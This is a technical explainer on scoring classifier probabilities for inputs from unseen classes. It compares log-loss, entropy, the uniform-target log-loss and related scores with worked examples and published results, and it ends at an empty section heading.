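# Scoring a classifier's uncertainty on classes it was never trained on

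## Why log-loss has no value for a class missing from training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are now neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they give a probability for every class on the list along with an answer. These probabilities help people decide how to act on the answer. For example, a hospital can send a scan to a second reader when the leading diagnosis has a probability of 55%, and may skip that step at 99%.

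Researchers usually score a classifier's probabilities with the log-loss, which compares the prediction with the true class. This works only when the true class is one the classifier was trained on. In use, classifiers also receive inputs from classes missing from the training data, such as a new disease or an animal from another continent. Researchers have no agreed way to score predictions on these inputs, and the first problem is how the log-loss is calculated.

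The K classes in the training data are the *known classes*. Any other class is an *unseen class*, and the classifier has no output for it.

### From logits to a loss

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number for each known class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

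Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and their sum is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 therefore give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again. If low logits for all three animals indicated that the photograph resembled none of them, softmax would remove that information. For any input, the probabilities of the known classes sum to 1.

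The log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. For a dog it would be 1.41, and for a horse 2.41. A lower loss is better. The loss is zero only when the probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Its average over a test set is called the negative log-likelihood (NLL) or negative log predictive density (NLPD), among other names.

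### Why the log-loss rewards honest probabilities

The log-loss is valued because it is a proper scoring rule, which is a stronger property than penalizing wrong answers. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a penalty as proper when a forecaster who believes the distribution q can do no better, on average, than to report q. It is strictly proper when every other report does worse.

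Take a blurry photograph, and suppose that among all photographs like it 70% show cats, 20% dogs and 10% horses. A classifier that reports exactly those numbers has an expected log-loss of

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.802.

An overconfident report of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.972. An overcautious report of one third for each animal has an expected loss of log 3, or 1.099. No report has an expected loss below 0.802, because the excess loss from reporting p when the truth is q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), which is never negative and is zero only when p and q are equal.

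One simple loss without this property is one minus the probability assigned to the true class. Under this loss, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.46, while reporting with certainty that the animal is a cat has an expected loss of 0.30. Training or selecting classifiers by this score would therefore reward exaggerated confidence.

The log-loss is also *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the class that occurred, not on how the rest was divided among the other classes. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (2019) describes it as well known that the log-loss is the only loss that is both local and strictly proper. Locality is convenient because the evaluator needs only one number from each prediction, but if that number is missing, the log-loss cannot be computed from the other probabilities.

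### A photograph of a zebra

Suppose two classifiers trained on cats, dogs and horses are shown a zebra. Classifier A gives horse 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each, while classifier B gives horse 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each. Most people would say that B has behaved better. Log-loss can't be used to compare them, because it is calculated from the probability of the true class, and neither classifier has a probability for "zebra". In the formal definition that Waghmare and Ziegel use, a scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome from the space that the forecast covers. A zebra is outside that space, so the loss is undefined.

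An evaluator can add "zebra" to the list of classes and set its probability to zero, which is what a three-class forecast implies if taken literally. The loss on a zebra is then −log 0, which is infinite, for A, B, and every other classifier with the same three outputs. A single zebra among 10,000 test photographs makes the NLPD of every one of these classifiers infinite. A programmer can hide the problem by putting a small floor under the probabilities, but the zebras still won't help rank the classifiers. With a floor of 10⁻¹², each zebra adds 27.6 to the total loss regardless of the prediction, so the zebras' share of the average reflects the floor and the number of zebras in the test set.

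The infinity comes from the logarithm. The Brier score, a strictly proper rule, adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and a target of one for the true class and zero for the rest. Under the same treatment it stays finite, at 1.96 for A and 1.33 for B. The missing zebra adds exactly 1 to both totals, so B scores better only because the sum of its squared probabilities is smaller. That sum is smallest for an even spread, whatever the photograph shows.

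Propriety guarantees that reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, but a classifier limited to cat, dog and horse cannot report the true distribution for a zebra, which puts all the probability on a class outside the list. Propriety also doesn't determine which of the distributions it can report is best. The uniform-target log-loss (minus the average log-probability over the known classes) assumes that an even spread is ideal, and that assumption has to be justified on other grounds. The alternative is to add a class to the list. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) labels every input from an unknown class as class c + 1, where c is the number of known classes, and adds a matching output to the classifier so that the log-loss is defined.

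The same problem arises outside image recognition. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a weather-service chatbot that sorts each message into one of K weather-related intents. Users will also send messages about other subjects, which usually have no meaningful match among those intents, but the classifier still has to produce a distribution over the K intents for each one.

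### Shifted inputs keep their labels

Log-loss is still defined for many unfamiliar inputs because their classes were in training. A horse photographed in fog may look like nothing in the training data, but "horse" is still one of the classifier's classes. Researchers call it *covariate shift* when the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) contrasts this with *semantic shift*, in which inputs come from classes that were absent from training.

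The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is used both for inputs from new classes and for shifted inputs from known classes. *COOkeD* (2025) reserves it for new classes and counts shifted inputs from known classes as in-distribution, on the ground that the classifier ought to be able to classify them. Other work applies the term to anything that differs from the training data. The narrower usage is more convenient for discussing scoring, so an OOD input here means one from an unseen class unless stated otherwise.

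An experiment in *Bayesian Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (Dutordoir, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference. The researchers trained three models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on Semeion, a separate collection of 1,593 digit images. The Semeion images are smaller, at 16 by 16 pixels, so the researchers padded them with blank pixels to fit. They called this an out-of-distribution test, but both collections contain the same ten digits, so the models have an output for every Semeion class and ordinary NLPD applies. The models were a convolutional neural network and two Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that average over many functions compatible with the data. The Gaussian processes were Conv-GP, an existing design, and TICK-GP, the researchers' own.

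| Model | Error rate | NLPD, all images | NLPD, misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 14.44% | 2.115 | 14.614 |
| TICK-GP | 16.26% | 0.474 | 1.941 |
| Conv-GP | 36.72% | 1.027 | 2.221 |

The network makes the fewest mistakes but has by far the worst NLPD. It is right about 86% of the time, yet its NLPD of 2.115 is barely better than the 2.303 (log 10) of a model that gives every digit a probability of one tenth. The Conv-GP is wrong more than twice as often as the network and has half its loss. Almost all of the network's loss, 2.11 of the 2.115, comes from the images it got wrong. Its average loss on those images is 14.614 (last column), which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about one in two million for the correct digit. For TICK-GP, the corresponding probability is about 14%.

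It is debatable whether such errors deserve so large a penalty, but log-loss does distinguish the models by comparing their probabilities with the true labels. If photographs of letters replaced the Semeion digits, the right-hand columns would be empty, because log-loss is computed from the probability given to the true label and these models give probabilities only for digits.

A usable score has not solved the underlying problem. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, say that neural networks often fail to give reliable uncertainty estimates, especially under covariate shift.

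### One benchmark, two sets of measurements

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to cover both situations. It benchmarks a range of methods for estimating uncertainty, using image, text and advertising data.

For shifted inputs, they used the ordinary scores: accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and a measure of calibration. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) and ImageNet (a thousand classes) in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. On the distorted CIFAR-10 images, the median NLL was 1.120 for a plain network and 0.653 for a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, had a median NLL of 0.871 and ranked fourth of the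 seven methods.

For inputs from unseen classes, Ovadia and colleagues dropped all of these scores except accuracy, because "there is no ground truth label for fully OOD inputs." They instead reported quantities that need no label. One is the maximum predicted probability, often called confidence. The other is the predictive entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which runs from zero when one class gets all the probability to log K when K classes share it equally. For the zebra, classifier A's entropy is 0.11, and classifier B's is 1.0985, just short of the maximum of 1.0986. Ovadia and colleagues expected good models to show high entropy on entirely out-of-distribution data, but when they tested models trained on MNIST digits with images of letters, most methods returned low entropy and high confidence.

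They still used accuracy, but measured it on a mixture of known and unseen classes and counted only predictions above a confidence threshold. Any prediction on an unseen class is necessarily wrong, so confident predictions there lower the accuracy. In a test on bacterial DNA with 10 known and 60 unseen classes, the classifiers were right about 80% of the time on the known classes alone. On the mixture, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or more.

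In their text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and described the other ten as "shifted" data. But the classifier had no output for those ten topics, so they are unseen classes in the sense used here, and Ovadia and colleagues examined them using confidence and entropy.

The usual reason for expecting high entropy on an unseen class rests on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, define *aleatoric* uncertainty as randomness in the data that more data cannot remove, given the kind of model in use. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the domain in which it is valid. A photograph too blurred to tell a cat from a dog creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a zebra shown to a classifier that was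 never trained on zebras creates epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues also class domain shift as epistemic, but they warn that whether the reported uncertainty rises under domain shift depends on the method.

In a deep ensemble, entropy may rise on an unseen class because the networks disagree. If one network in a pair gives the zebra 0.90 for horse and 0.05 for dog, and the other gives it 0.05 for horse and 0.90 for dog, their average is 0.475 for each, which has higher entropy than either prediction. But two networks that both gave a blurry photograph 0.475 for horse and 0.475 for dog would produce the same average, so the averaged probabilities alone can't distinguish ignorance of the class from ambiguity in the image.

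Entropy is also not a proper scoring rule, as Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge, so trivial predictions can achieve the best value. Their results hint at this problem. When the CIFAR-10 models were tested on photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, although it ranked fourth by NLL on distorted images and applies the same constant to every input, familiar or not. A three-class classifier that assigned a probability of one third to each class for every photograph would have perfect entropy on zebras, which were missing from its training, but also on cats, which were not.

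## Log-losses that treat the uniform prediction as ideal

One way to give the zebra a log-loss is to calculate the loss for every known class in turn, as if each were the true one, and take the average. For a prediction p over K known classes, this *uniform-target log-loss* is

L(p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ.

Classifier A gave horse a probability of 0.98, so its log-losses are 0.02 for horse and 4.61 each for cat and dog, and its L is 3.08. Classifier B spread its probability almost evenly and scores better, with an L of 1.10.

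Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, used this formula to train networks that assign a class, such as road or car, to each pixel of a street scene. They wanted to detect objects on the road that belong to none of the classes. They retrained a network already trained on street scenes, keeping the ordinary log-loss for street-scene pixels. For 46,751 everyday photographs, filtered to exclude objects from the street-scene classes, they used the log-loss averaged over all classes, which pulls predictions towards an even spread. Detection of unfamiliar objects then improved on two separate collections of road obstacles.

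### Why the minimum is log K

Chan and colleagues find the lowest possible value with Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the average of some logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ ≤ log((1/K) Σₖ pₖ) = log(1/K) = −log K.

The middle step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Changing the signs gives L(p) ≥ log K. The two sides are equal only when all the pₖ are equal, so only the uniform prediction reaches the minimum. With three classes the minimum is 1.0986, and classifier B's loss is about 0.0001 higher.

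The amount by which a prediction misses the minimum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing u for the uniform distribution,

KL(u‖p) = Σₖ (1/K) log((1/K)/pₖ) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ = L(p) − log K,

and therefore L(p) = log K + KL(u‖p). Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, split the divergence in the same way, into a cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which is L, and a constant.

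This is the same divergence that measured the extra expected loss from a dishonest report on the blurry photograph, with the uniform distribution in place of the true one. So L is what the expected log-loss would be if the zebra's label were drawn at random from cat, dog and horse, in which case the uniform prediction would be honest. A real zebra is never any of the three, so the uniform target has to be justified some other way. For example, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* proves that the uniform prediction has the best worst case.

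### Other distances from uniform

Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives a more familiar quantity:

KL(p‖u) = Σₖ pₖ log(K pₖ) = log K − H(p),

where H is the predictive entropy. Ranking predictions by entropy is therefore also a way of ranking them by distance from uniform, with the divergence taken in the opposite direction. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* (2019) sets the ideal for OOD inputs at the maximum entropy, which is about 2.303 for ten classes, and also reports the average of the maximum predicted probability on them.

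Another option is the squared distance from the uniform prediction, Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K)², which simplifies to Σₖ pₖ² − 1/K. This differs only by a constant from the Brier score for an input from an untrained class, such as a zebra, when that class is added to the list with probability zero.

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, built a log-loss from the maximum probability alone. Their "modified NLPD" for an input from an unseen class is

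−log( K(1 − p_max) / (K − 1) ),

where p_max is the maximum predicted probability. The quantity 1 − p_max is the probability left over for everything except the favourite class. The factor K/(K − 1) rescales it to equal 1 at the uniform prediction, where the loss is then zero.

Each score in the table below runs between the two values in its row.

| Score | Formula | Uniform prediction | All probability on one class |
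|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-target log-loss | −(1/K) Σ log pₖ | log K | infinite |
| KL(u‖p) | L(p) − log K | 0 | infinite |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | log K | 0 |
| KL(p‖u) | log K − H(p) | 0 | log K |
| Maximum probability | p_max | 1/K | 1 |
| Squared distance | Σ pₖ² − 1/K | 0 | 1 − 1/K |
| Modified NLPD | −log(K(1 − p_max)/(K − 1)) | 0 | infinite |

All seven scores are best when the prediction is uniform and worst when one class gets all the probability. Scores that use the logarithm of pₖ or of 1 − p_max can grow without limit. Entropy stays bounded because it multiplies the logarithm of pₖ by pₖ, and the product goes to zero as pₖ does.

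### A ten-class example

The scores can rank predictions between the two extremes differently. For example, a classifier with ten known classes might make one of three predictions for an input from an unseen class. The *uniform* prediction gives every class 0.1. The *one-favourite* prediction gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The *two-favourite* prediction gives two classes just under 0.5 each and the other eight 0.000001 each.

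| Score | Uniform | One favourite | Two favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-target log-loss | 2.30 | 4.15 | 11.19 |
| Entropy | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Maximum probability | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Modified NLPD | 0 | 2.30 | 0.59 |

The two-favourite prediction is closer to the ideal than the one-favourite prediction when measured by entropy, maximum probability, squared distance or the modified NLPD, but far worse when measured by the uniform-target log-loss.

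The difference comes from the eight classes with almost no probability. L gives every class a weight of one tenth. The log-loss for a class with probability 10⁻⁶ is 13.8, so these eight contribute 11.05 of the total of 11.19. The entropy weights each class by its own probability, so the same eight contribute about 0.0001. If their probabilities fell to 10⁻¹², L would nearly double to 22.24, while the entropy would stay at 0.69 and the maximum probability at 0.50. If they rose to 0.01, leaving 0.46 for each favourite, L would drop to 3.84, which is better than the one-favourite prediction. A prediction therefore gets a bad L because it gives almost no probability to a large share of the known classes, not because it has two favourites.

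It could be strange to penalize a classifier for nearly ruling out a class. Suppose the ten classes are animals, including horse and donkey, and the photograph shows a mule. Assigning about half the probability to horse and half to donkey, with almost none for frog, is arguably sensible, and many people would prefer it to 91% horse. But someone who thinks a classifier should claim no knowledge about a class it was never trained on would also count near-certainty that the animal isn't a frog as a mistake. The choice between L and entropy therefore depends on why the uniform prediction is treated as ideal.

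Chan and colleagues write that minimizing their loss is equivalent to maximizing the entropy. Both have their only optimum at the uniform prediction, but they can rank non-uniform predictions differently, as the ten-class example shows. Real networks' predictions on unseen classes are nearly always non-uniform.

### Different slopes in training

The two directions of the divergence also differ as training objectives. A network learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Huang and colleagues point out that the gradient of KL(u‖p) is the average of the ordinary log-loss gradients for all the labels. For the logit zₖ, this average is pₖ − 1/K. Minimizing the other direction, KL(p‖u), is equivalent to maximizing entropy, and its gradient for the same logit is pₖ(log pₖ + H(p)).

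For the one-favourite prediction, the gradient with respect to the favourite's logit is 0.81 for L and 0.37 for the entropy objective, so both push the logit down. If the network is even more confident and gives the nine other classes only 0.000001 each, the gradient of L rises to 0.90, but that of the entropy objective falls to about 0.0001. So L strongly corrects a network that is already almost certain about an unfamiliar input, while the entropy objective barely corrects it.

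*Outlier Exposure* is a training method that shows a classifier outliers with the uniform distribution as their target. *AOE* (2026) analyses a single training step under this objective and finds that it shrinks the differences between logits. A gradient step of size η changes the gap between two logits, zᵢ − zⱼ, by −η(pᵢ − pⱼ). The class with the larger logit also has the larger probability, so the gap narrows as long as the step is small enough not to overshoot. *AOE* calls the result "over-softening". Some narrowing is intended, since the logits of a uniform prediction are all equal, but the differences may have held information, such as a mule's resemblance to a horse.

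### How much the rankings differ on real predictions

The ten-class example is deliberately extreme. Yilmaz and Toraman (*D2U*, 2022) compared the scores on real classifiers' predictions, using six collections of requests to voice assistants and similar systems. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to sort requests into 7 to 175 known intents. Then they tested how well each score separated requests with known intents from requests with other intents.

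They measured the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random input from outside the list as more uncertain than a random input from a known class, counting ties as one half. An uninformative score gets 50%, and perfect separation gets 100%.

| Collection (known classes) | Maximum probability | Entropy | Uniform-target log-loss | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
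| SNIPS (7) | 95.45 | 95.70 | 96.33 | 95.50 |
| TOP (16) | 74.23 | 74.19 | 73.24 | 74.26 |
| HWU64 (46) | 79.29 | 80.90 | 80.32 | 79.95 |
| Banking (77) | 94.92 | 96.66 | 97.03 | 95.88 |
| CLINC (150) | 95.34 | 95.90 | 96.32 | 95.52 |
| ACID (175) | 90.93 | 91.98 | 92.01 | 91.54 |

The uniform-target log-loss L has a higher AUROC than entropy on four collections and a lower one on two, always by less than one percentage point. It exceeds maximum probability by about one to two points on five collections but falls below it on TOP. So L and entropy do disagree in practice, but this barely affects how well they detect unfamiliar requests in these tests. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The average of L over the same requests could still differ greatly from the average entropy, because a few classes with probabilities near zero can make L very large without changing the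 order much.

In Yilmaz and Toraman's results, the Euclidean distance from uniform, the cosine distance from uniform and the standard deviation of the probabilities have exactly the same AUROC on every collection. Their AUROCs must be equal because all three scores are increasing functions of Σ pₖ² alone, so they rank any set of predictions in the same order. Another of their scores, the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, equals (L(p) − H(p))/2 and so combines the two quantities compared above.

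A less obvious match involves temperature scaling. When Yilmaz and Toraman divided the logits by 1,000 before taking the maximum probability, the AUROC came within 0.2 points of the result for L on five of the six collections. At so high a temperature, the order of the maximum probabilities depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit stands above the average logit. The uniform-target log-loss can also be written in logits:

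L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ.

When one class dominates, the first term is close to the largest logit, so L is close to the same gap. L therefore depends on how low the logits of the other classes are. The maximum probability at ordinary temperature mostly loses this information.

Anyone implementing the score should check that the prediction, not the uniform distribution, is inside the logarithm. With the uniform distribution inside, the cross-entropy is −Σ pₖ log(1/K), which is log K for every prediction. Yilmaz and Toraman's definitions, read literally, put the uniform distribution inside, but their scores vary between requests, so their program must have had the prediction there.

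### Scores reported as NLPD on unseen classes

Most evaluations don't compute a log-loss on unseen classes. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, use predictive entropy instead, as Ovadia and colleagues did, and add detection measures based on it. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, trained on five classes of a ten-class image dataset and held back the other five. They examined the entropy on both halves and summarized the difference with a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence compares the outputs for known and held-back classes, so it doesn't measure distance from uniform. It would even be large for a network that was uncertain about the known classes and confident about the others.

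Meronen and colleagues reported a log-loss for held-back classes in the same table as the ordinary NLPD. They trained networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (plane, car, bird, cat and deer) and tested them on 5,000 images from those classes and 5,000 from the other five. The networks differed only in one layer's activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. Options included the standard ReLU and the researchers' own Matérn functions, which were meant to make a network more uncertain far from its training data.

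| Activation | Accuracy, known classes | NLPD, known classes | Modified NLPD, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn-5/2 | 97.4% | 0.110 | 0.754 |
| RBF | 97.3% | 0.099 | 0.801 |
| SIREN | 97.2% | 0.106 | 1.62 |
| ERF | 97.5% | 0.147 | 2.73 |
| ReLU | 97.3% | 0.181 | infinite |
| Step | 21.7% | 1.52 | 0.114 |

Five of these networks are almost equally accurate, and their NLPD on known classes varies by less than 0.1. On unseen classes, their scores range from 0.754 to infinity. A score of 0.754 corresponds to a typical maximum probability of about 62%, and 2.73 to about 95%. The step network has the best score, but its accuracy is close to the 20% expected from guessing. It predicts nearly equal class probabilities for every input, and Meronen and colleagues dismiss its score as arbitrary.

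The held-back classes may not have been truly unseen. Most of each network consisted of frozen layers with weights from a public repository of CIFAR-10 models, and those layers may have already learned from all ten classes. If so, the held-back classes would be easier to recognize as different from the training classes than truly new classes would be.

The infinite value for ReLU is partly due to rounding in computer arithmetic. Suppose a five-class network produces the logits 20, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The four smaller classes have a combined probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the modified NLPD should be 18.4. In single precision, which many neural networks use, the largest class's probability rounds to exactly 1. Subtracting it from 1 then gives zero, which makes both the loss and the test-set average infinite. The uniform-target log-loss for the same logits, calculated with the logit formula,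 is 16.0.

Meronen and colleagues call their measure "not a standard metric", and it isn't interchangeable with the uniform-target log-loss. A five-class prediction with a maximum of 62% has an L at least 0.38 above log 5, and reaches that value only if the other four classes share the rest equally. L grows without bound as the probability of any of those four approaches zero, while the modified NLPD stays at 0.754.

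Other formulas could go under the same heading. An evaluator might divide the entropy by log K, as Chan and colleagues do to get an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and then take minus the logarithm. Like the modified NLPD, the result is zero at uniform and infinite at complete certainty. In the ten-class example it gives 1.53 for one favourite and 1.20 for two, so it ranks the two predictions in the same order as entropy and the opposite order from L. The uniform-target log-loss also has no settled name. Chan and colleagues describe it as the negative log-likelihood averaged over all classes, while Yilmaz and Toraman treat it as one of several distances to uniform. A table entry labelled "NLPD, unseen classes" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

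### Comparing classifiers with different numbers of classes

Raw values of L are comparable only between classifiers with the same K, because the minimum of L rises with K. It is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. A thousand-class classifier with a perfect score therefore has a much higher L than classifier A, which scored 3.08 when it was 98% sure that the zebra was a horse.

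Subtracting log K leaves KL(u‖p), which is zero at the uniform prediction for any K, but its scale away from zero still depends on K. If a classifier assigns 0.9 to one class and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the rest, the divergence is 0.51 with two classes, 1.76 with ten and 2.29 with a thousand. A smaller value may therefore only reflect fewer classes.

Adding classes can raise or lower the divergence. With two favourites again and a probability of 0.000001 for each of the other classes, it is 3.97 with three classes, 8.89 with ten and 6.88 with a thousand. It rises from three classes to ten because the nearly excluded classes make up a larger share of the list. It falls from ten to a thousand because KL(u‖p) compares every probability with an even share of 1/K, and 0.000001 is 100,000 times smaller than an even share among ten classes but only 1,000 times smaller than one among a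 thousand.

Dividing the entropy by log K has a similar problem. A prediction that splits all its probability evenly between two classes has a normalized entropy of 1.00 when there are only two classes, 0.30 when there are ten and 0.10 when there are a thousand.

The uniform prediction depends on how a classifier's designers divide up its classes. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the classifier gives each a probability of one third when shown a zebra. This earns a perfect score. The designers then replace "dog" with eight breeds, which makes ten classes. If the classifier still gives one third to cat and one third to horse, and splits the remaining third equally among the breeds, its L is 2.76, which is 0.46 above the minimum. To get a perfect score, it would now have to give dogs a total probability of 0.8.

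## The case for maximal uncertainty on unseen classes

A classifier that gives cat, dog and horse a probability of one third each when shown a zebra gets the best possible value on every score above. The strongest argument for this ideal treats prediction as a game against an opponent who sees the prediction and then picks the label distribution that gives it the highest loss. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) show that the uniform prediction loses least in this game if the classifier has learned nothing about the labels of unfamiliar inputs.

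### The best worst case

For the log-loss, the proof takes only a few lines. The classifier predicts p, and the opponent then chooses the probability qₖ that each known class k is the true one. The expected loss is

Σₖ qₖ (−log pₖ).

This is a weighted average of K losses, and the opponent sets the weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and the opponent reaches that term by putting all the weight on the class the classifier thought least likely. The worst-case loss is therefore

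W(p) = −log minₖ pₖ.

The K probabilities sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/K, and W(p) is at least log K. If the smallest is exactly 1/K, the others must also be 1/K, or the total would exceed 1. So only the uniform prediction reaches the minimum.

Classifier A gave horse 0.98 and cat and dog 0.01 each, so its worst-case loss is 4.61, which occurs if the opponent chooses cat or dog. Classifier B's near-even prediction has a worst-case loss of 1.11, close to the minimum of 1.10.

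The Brier score's worst case is also lowest at the uniform prediction, where it equals 1 − 1/K. Liu and colleagues state the result for Bregman scores, a wider family that includes both log-loss and the Brier score. Their printed formula swaps the forecast and the truth, and they call a function concave although both of their examples of it are convex. The direct proof for log-loss avoids these errors.

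Liu and colleagues limit the result to strictly proper scoring rules, but the loss doesn't have to be proper. For example, one minus the probability of the true class isn't a proper loss, yet its worst case, 1 − minₖ pₖ, is also lowest only at the uniform prediction. The uniform prediction minimizes the worst-case loss because the opponent may pick any class and the loss treats all classes alike.

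### Maximum entropy as insurance

The general proof uses a theorem from Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004). They consider a forecaster who knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set. Under the maximum entropy principle, whose rationale has long been controversial, the forecaster should adopt the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid show that, if the set is closed and convex, this distribution also has the lowest worst-case expected log-loss under very general conditions. They trace this result back at least to Topsøe in 1979, and they extend it to other losses by defining a version of entropy for each loss.

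The uniform prediction minimizes worst-case expected loss when the set contains every distribution over the known classes, but it may no longer do so when the forecaster knows more. Suppose the forecaster knows that horse is the right label for at least half of the unfamiliar inputs. The highest-entropy distribution that fits this is 0.5 for horse and 0.25 each for cat and dog. Its worst-case expected loss is 1.04, compared with 1.10 for the uniform prediction, so a cautious forecaster shouldn't predict uniformly here.

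Grünwald and Dawid don't recommend the maximum entropy principle. They describe their stance as "philosophically neutral" and warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. One familiar objection is that these methods prepare for the worst case however unlikely it is. For example, a forecaster who gives horse 0.90 and the other two classes 0.05 each has an expected log-loss of 0.39 if those probabilities are right, while the uniform forecaster's is 1.10. If an opponent picks the label, the first forecaster's loss is 3.00 and the uniform forecaster's is still 1.10. Uniform probabilities therefore add 0.70 to the loss in the first case and remove 1.90 in the second, so they are the better choice only if the second case is likely enough.

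### The opponent can only choose known classes

A more serious problem with using the theorem as a guide to unseen classes is that Liu and colleagues define the label as one of the numbers 1 to K for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Their opponent can call the zebra a cat, a dog or a horse, but not a zebra. Yet their own examples of unfamiliar inputs include photographs of objects shown to a digit classifier and the off-topic messages to the weather chatbot, and none of the K labels is correct for these.

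If the opponent could also choose an unseen class, every prediction would have an infinite worst-case log-loss, so the minimax argument would give no reason to prefer the uniform one. The argument still holds under the Brier score. The score for an unseen class is then 1 + Σ pₖ², which is at least as high as the score for any known class and is lowest when the probabilities are equal. If the three-class classifier had a fourth output for "something else", the minimax prediction given by the theorem would be 0.25 for each of the four outcomes.

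The theorem applies directly to unfamiliar inputs from known classes, such as the horse in fog, but evaluators can already score those with ordinary log-loss.

A defender of the theorem could reinterpret the label as the known class whose treatment would suit the input best. If a zoo has enclosures only for cats, dogs and horses, a zebra has to go into one of them, and one choice is better than the others. This makes the label well defined, but it also makes the opponent implausible, since the zebra clearly belongs with the horses.

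Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote. Their uniform strategy assumes that the distribution on unfamiliar inputs is adversarial and that the classes are semantically distinct. They illustrate the adversarial case with a cancer model, where the true diagnosis is a different type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They say that a non-uniform prediction is still sensible when an unseen class is related to a known one, as pickup trucks are to trucks, but that this case is outside the scope of their analysis.

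### When the classifier isn't sure an input is unfamiliar

The argument so far covers inputs that are known to be unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues' full solution mixes the learned prediction, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar, with the uniform prediction, weighted by the probability that it is unfamiliar. They use this solution to argue that a classifier has to estimate, at least implicitly, how far an input lies from its training data. Their proof treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs as two regions that don't overlap, so the mixture reduces to the learned prediction in the familiar region and the uniform prediction in the unfamiliar one.

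If the classifier can't determine which region an input belongs to, the mixture no longer has the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose a photograph has an 80% chance of being familiar. If it is familiar, the probabilities for cat, dog and horse are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If not, an opponent picks the label. The mixture gives 0.627, 0.227 and 0.147, and the opponent's best reply is horse, for an expected log-loss of 1.04. A prediction of 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 has a worst-case expected loss of 0.99. By Grünwald and Dawid's theorem, this is the lowest possible, because the prediction has the highest entropy of all the distributions the opponent could bring about. The prediction comes from multiplying the learned probabilities by 0.8 and using the remaining 0.2 to raise the lowest ones until they are equal.

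A classifier that is 80% sure an input is familiar shouldn't give a uniform prediction, even if the input turns out to be from an unseen class, such as a zebra. The uniform-target log-loss will still penalise the classifier, partly for failing to recognise the zebra as unfamiliar. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a different skill from choosing sensible probabilities for them once they have been recognised as unfamiliar.

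### Average loss and worst-case loss

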